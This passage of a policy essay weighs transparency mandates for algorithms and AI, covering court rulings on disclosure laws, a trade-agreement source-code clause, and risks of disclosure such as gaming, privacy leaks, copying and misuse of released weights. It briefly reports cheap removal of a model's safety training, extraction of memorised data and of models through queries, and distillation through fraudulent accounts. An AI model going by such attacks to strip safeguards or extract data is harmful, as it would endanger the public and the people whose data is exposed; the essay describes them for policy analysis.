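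The judges suggested that the state could instead require platforms to disclose a sample of the posts they removed, without explaining why. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) objects that the court admitted its alternatives might be unconstitutional too. In February 2025 California conceded that these provisions violated the First Amendment and agreed to pay X almost $350,000 in legal fees, according to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025). The rest of the law survived, including a requirement that platforms describe how they respond to users' complaints.

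Bernal relied on a later ruling, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), which concerned an Oregon law that makes drug companies report costs, profits and the reasons for large price rises. The Ninth Circuit classed the required reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, though Judge Carlos Bea dissented over the parts that reveal pricing strategy.

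On 9 November 2026, nine days before the xAI hearing, the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court distinguished between a company's figures for its own emissions and purchased energy, its figures about its suppliers and customers, and its predictions of how climate change might affect the business.

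| Law | What companies must state | Scrutiny | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 587 | How they define hate speech, disinformation and similar categories | Strict | State conceded |
| Oregon's drug price law | Costs, profits and reasons for price rises | Intermediate | Upheld |
| California SB 253 | Emissions from their own operations and purchased energy | Intermediate | Not blocked |
| California SB 253 | Other indirect emissions, such as suppliers' | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
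| California SB 261 | Financial risks from climate change | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
| AB 2013 | Facts about training data | Intermediate, in the trial court | Not blocked, appeal pending |

A summary of training data seems most like a company's report of its own emissions, since the developer holds the data and knows what it did with it. xAI could object that such a summary also covers facts about other people, such as whether a picture is under copyright or a record is personal. Measured test results also seem fairly safe. The risk assessments that SB 53 requires from frontier developers are more open to legal challenge because they involve predictions, which is part of the reason SB 261 was blocked. A law that made a chatbot developer state how its model defines disinformation would closely resemble AB 587. Requiring developers to publish decision criteria is therefore legally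 easy for a loan model and hard for a chat model on political subjects.

PhRMA (2026), the drugmakers' association, has asked the Supreme Court to overturn *Stolfi*. It also objects to the decision's property ruling, which it says prevents drug companies from ever bringing a takings claim over a trade secret. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

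Under Oregon's law, companies send everything to the state, which must not post a trade secret unless the public interest requires it. By December 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the state had never published one. SB 53 has a similar protection for trade secrets, but AB 2013 does not. This kind of protection makes a takings claim much harder, but if nobody reviews the trade secret claims, companies can use it to keep whatever they like from the public.

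### Source code in trade agreements

Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, bars the three governments from requiring access to source code, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, selling or using software from one another's companies. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". The source code clause in the CPTPP, an older Pacific trade pact, covers only mass-market software and doesn't mention algorithms.

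This definition covers the toy loan formula and the procedure that trained it. But the clause protects an algorithm only as expressed in source code, and a learned rule is mostly in the weights. A Mexican law that required an American lender to disclose test results or a weights file would arguably fall outside the clause. However, the lender could argue that its scoring code and weights are one piece of software, and no trade panel seems to have decided the question.

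An exception lets regulators and courts require a company to preserve source code or an algorithm and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. An authority that suspects discrimination could use this exception, but it probably doesn't cover a rule that every company must file its code before launch, when nobody suspects anything. The exception also doesn't mention independent auditors, researchers or the public. The digital trade chapter doesn't apply to government purchases, so an agency can demand the code of a program it buys.

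The clause protects foreign companies, so it doesn't exempt American developers from American law. It matters more for what Canada and Mexico can require of American developers. The US position has changed twice. The first Trump administration negotiated the clause. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for similar rules at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies. The second Trump administration has sought such clauses again, including in an agreement it signed with Malaysia in October 2025.

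The three countries were due to review the North American agreement on 1 July 2026 and decide whether to extend it by 16 years. It is unclear whether they have agreed to an extension or to any change in the clause. Without an extension, they must hold a review every year, and the agreement expires in 2036. A country can also leave with six months' notice.

### Gaming

Publishing a factor lets people cheat if they can change it without changing the quality it is supposed to measure. If a refused loan applicant pays off 5,000 euros of debt to qualify, she becomes a safer borrower, and publishing the rule has done some good. But if she moves the debt into her brother's name, her score rises just as much and the lender's risk doesn't change. She could also give a friend's address in an unflagged postcode. Nobody can game a factor such as age or an old exam result, so fear of gaming is a poor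 reason to keep those secret. Lenders can often check the factors that people can fake, but at a cost.

In X's 2023 ranking formula, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Replies are meant to measure interest, but anyone can get them by deliberately posting something wrong.

The risk of gaming comes from disclosing anything that shows the exact rule: numerical criteria, hand-written code or the weights of a small model. Unlimited queries create the same risk, because an applicant can keep trying inputs until one passes. This is consistent with Cofone and Strandburg's argument that firms can often reveal their features safely, since a list of features is less useful for cheating without the weights or thresholds. Disclosing only to a regulator or auditor removes nearly all the risk, but the neighbour then has to rely on them to find the postcode penalty.

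With evaluations, the likely cheat is the developer, so the results should be public and at least some of the test questions secret.

### Personal data

Most of the privacy risk comes from the training data, and removing names doesn't eliminate it. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings from nearly half a million unnamed subscribers. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed in 2008 that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Someone who had heard a colleague talk about a few films could find out what else the colleague had watched.

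A model's weights can also reveal its training data. The toy model's three numbers can't contain 50,000 applications, but a large language model is large enough to memorise passages. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues used only queries to recover more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, some with names and phone numbers. A developer that withholds its training data can therefore still expose some of it through the product.

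Showing the data only to inspectors greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The inspectors still see people's records, and the records can be leaked by accident, as Rotterdam's were. Outsiders can instead send a program to run on the data and receive only totals and averages. This protects people in large groups, but if a postcode has only one applicant under 20, the average income for that group reveals her income.

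### Copying

A rival that gets a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. But a rival can also copy a model by using it as a customer would. If the toy lender's website displayed scores, three well-chosen applications would reveal all three weights. Tramèr and colleagues extracted models from commercial services this way in 2016. Chat models are far too large to extract this way, so a rival trains its own model on their answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

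Given that background, a developer can hardly justify refusing an auditor ten thousand queries for fear of copying. That fear is reasonable for weights and for detailed accounts of how the developer selected its data, but most of it goes away if the auditor inspects them on the developer's own machines and can't take a copy. A copy held by the auditor would give thieves a second place to steal from.

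### Misuse of released weights

A developer that runs its model as a service can block an abusive customer or repair a weak safeguard, but it can't recall a weights file once people have downloaded it. In 2023 Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights.

The reply to this objection concerns marginal risk, which is how much a released model adds to what people could already do with a search engine or another model. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring instead. Today's models are far more capable, so that conclusion may no longer hold. Open weights also have benefits that a narrower release would lose, since much of the research on finding hidden faults uses open models.

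Sharing the weights only with auditors removes the risk of publishing them, unless they are stolen. A report of evaluation results can pose a smaller risk of the same kind if it lists the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards.

Developers can also make an open model less dangerous by leaving material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked much of that knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, though they could use it if a user supplied it in the prompt. CAIDP, a policy group that supports California's law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against this kind of misuse, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer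 has done it without data transparency. In its AB 2013 summary, OpenAI doesn't say whether its data cleaning removed anything about weapons.
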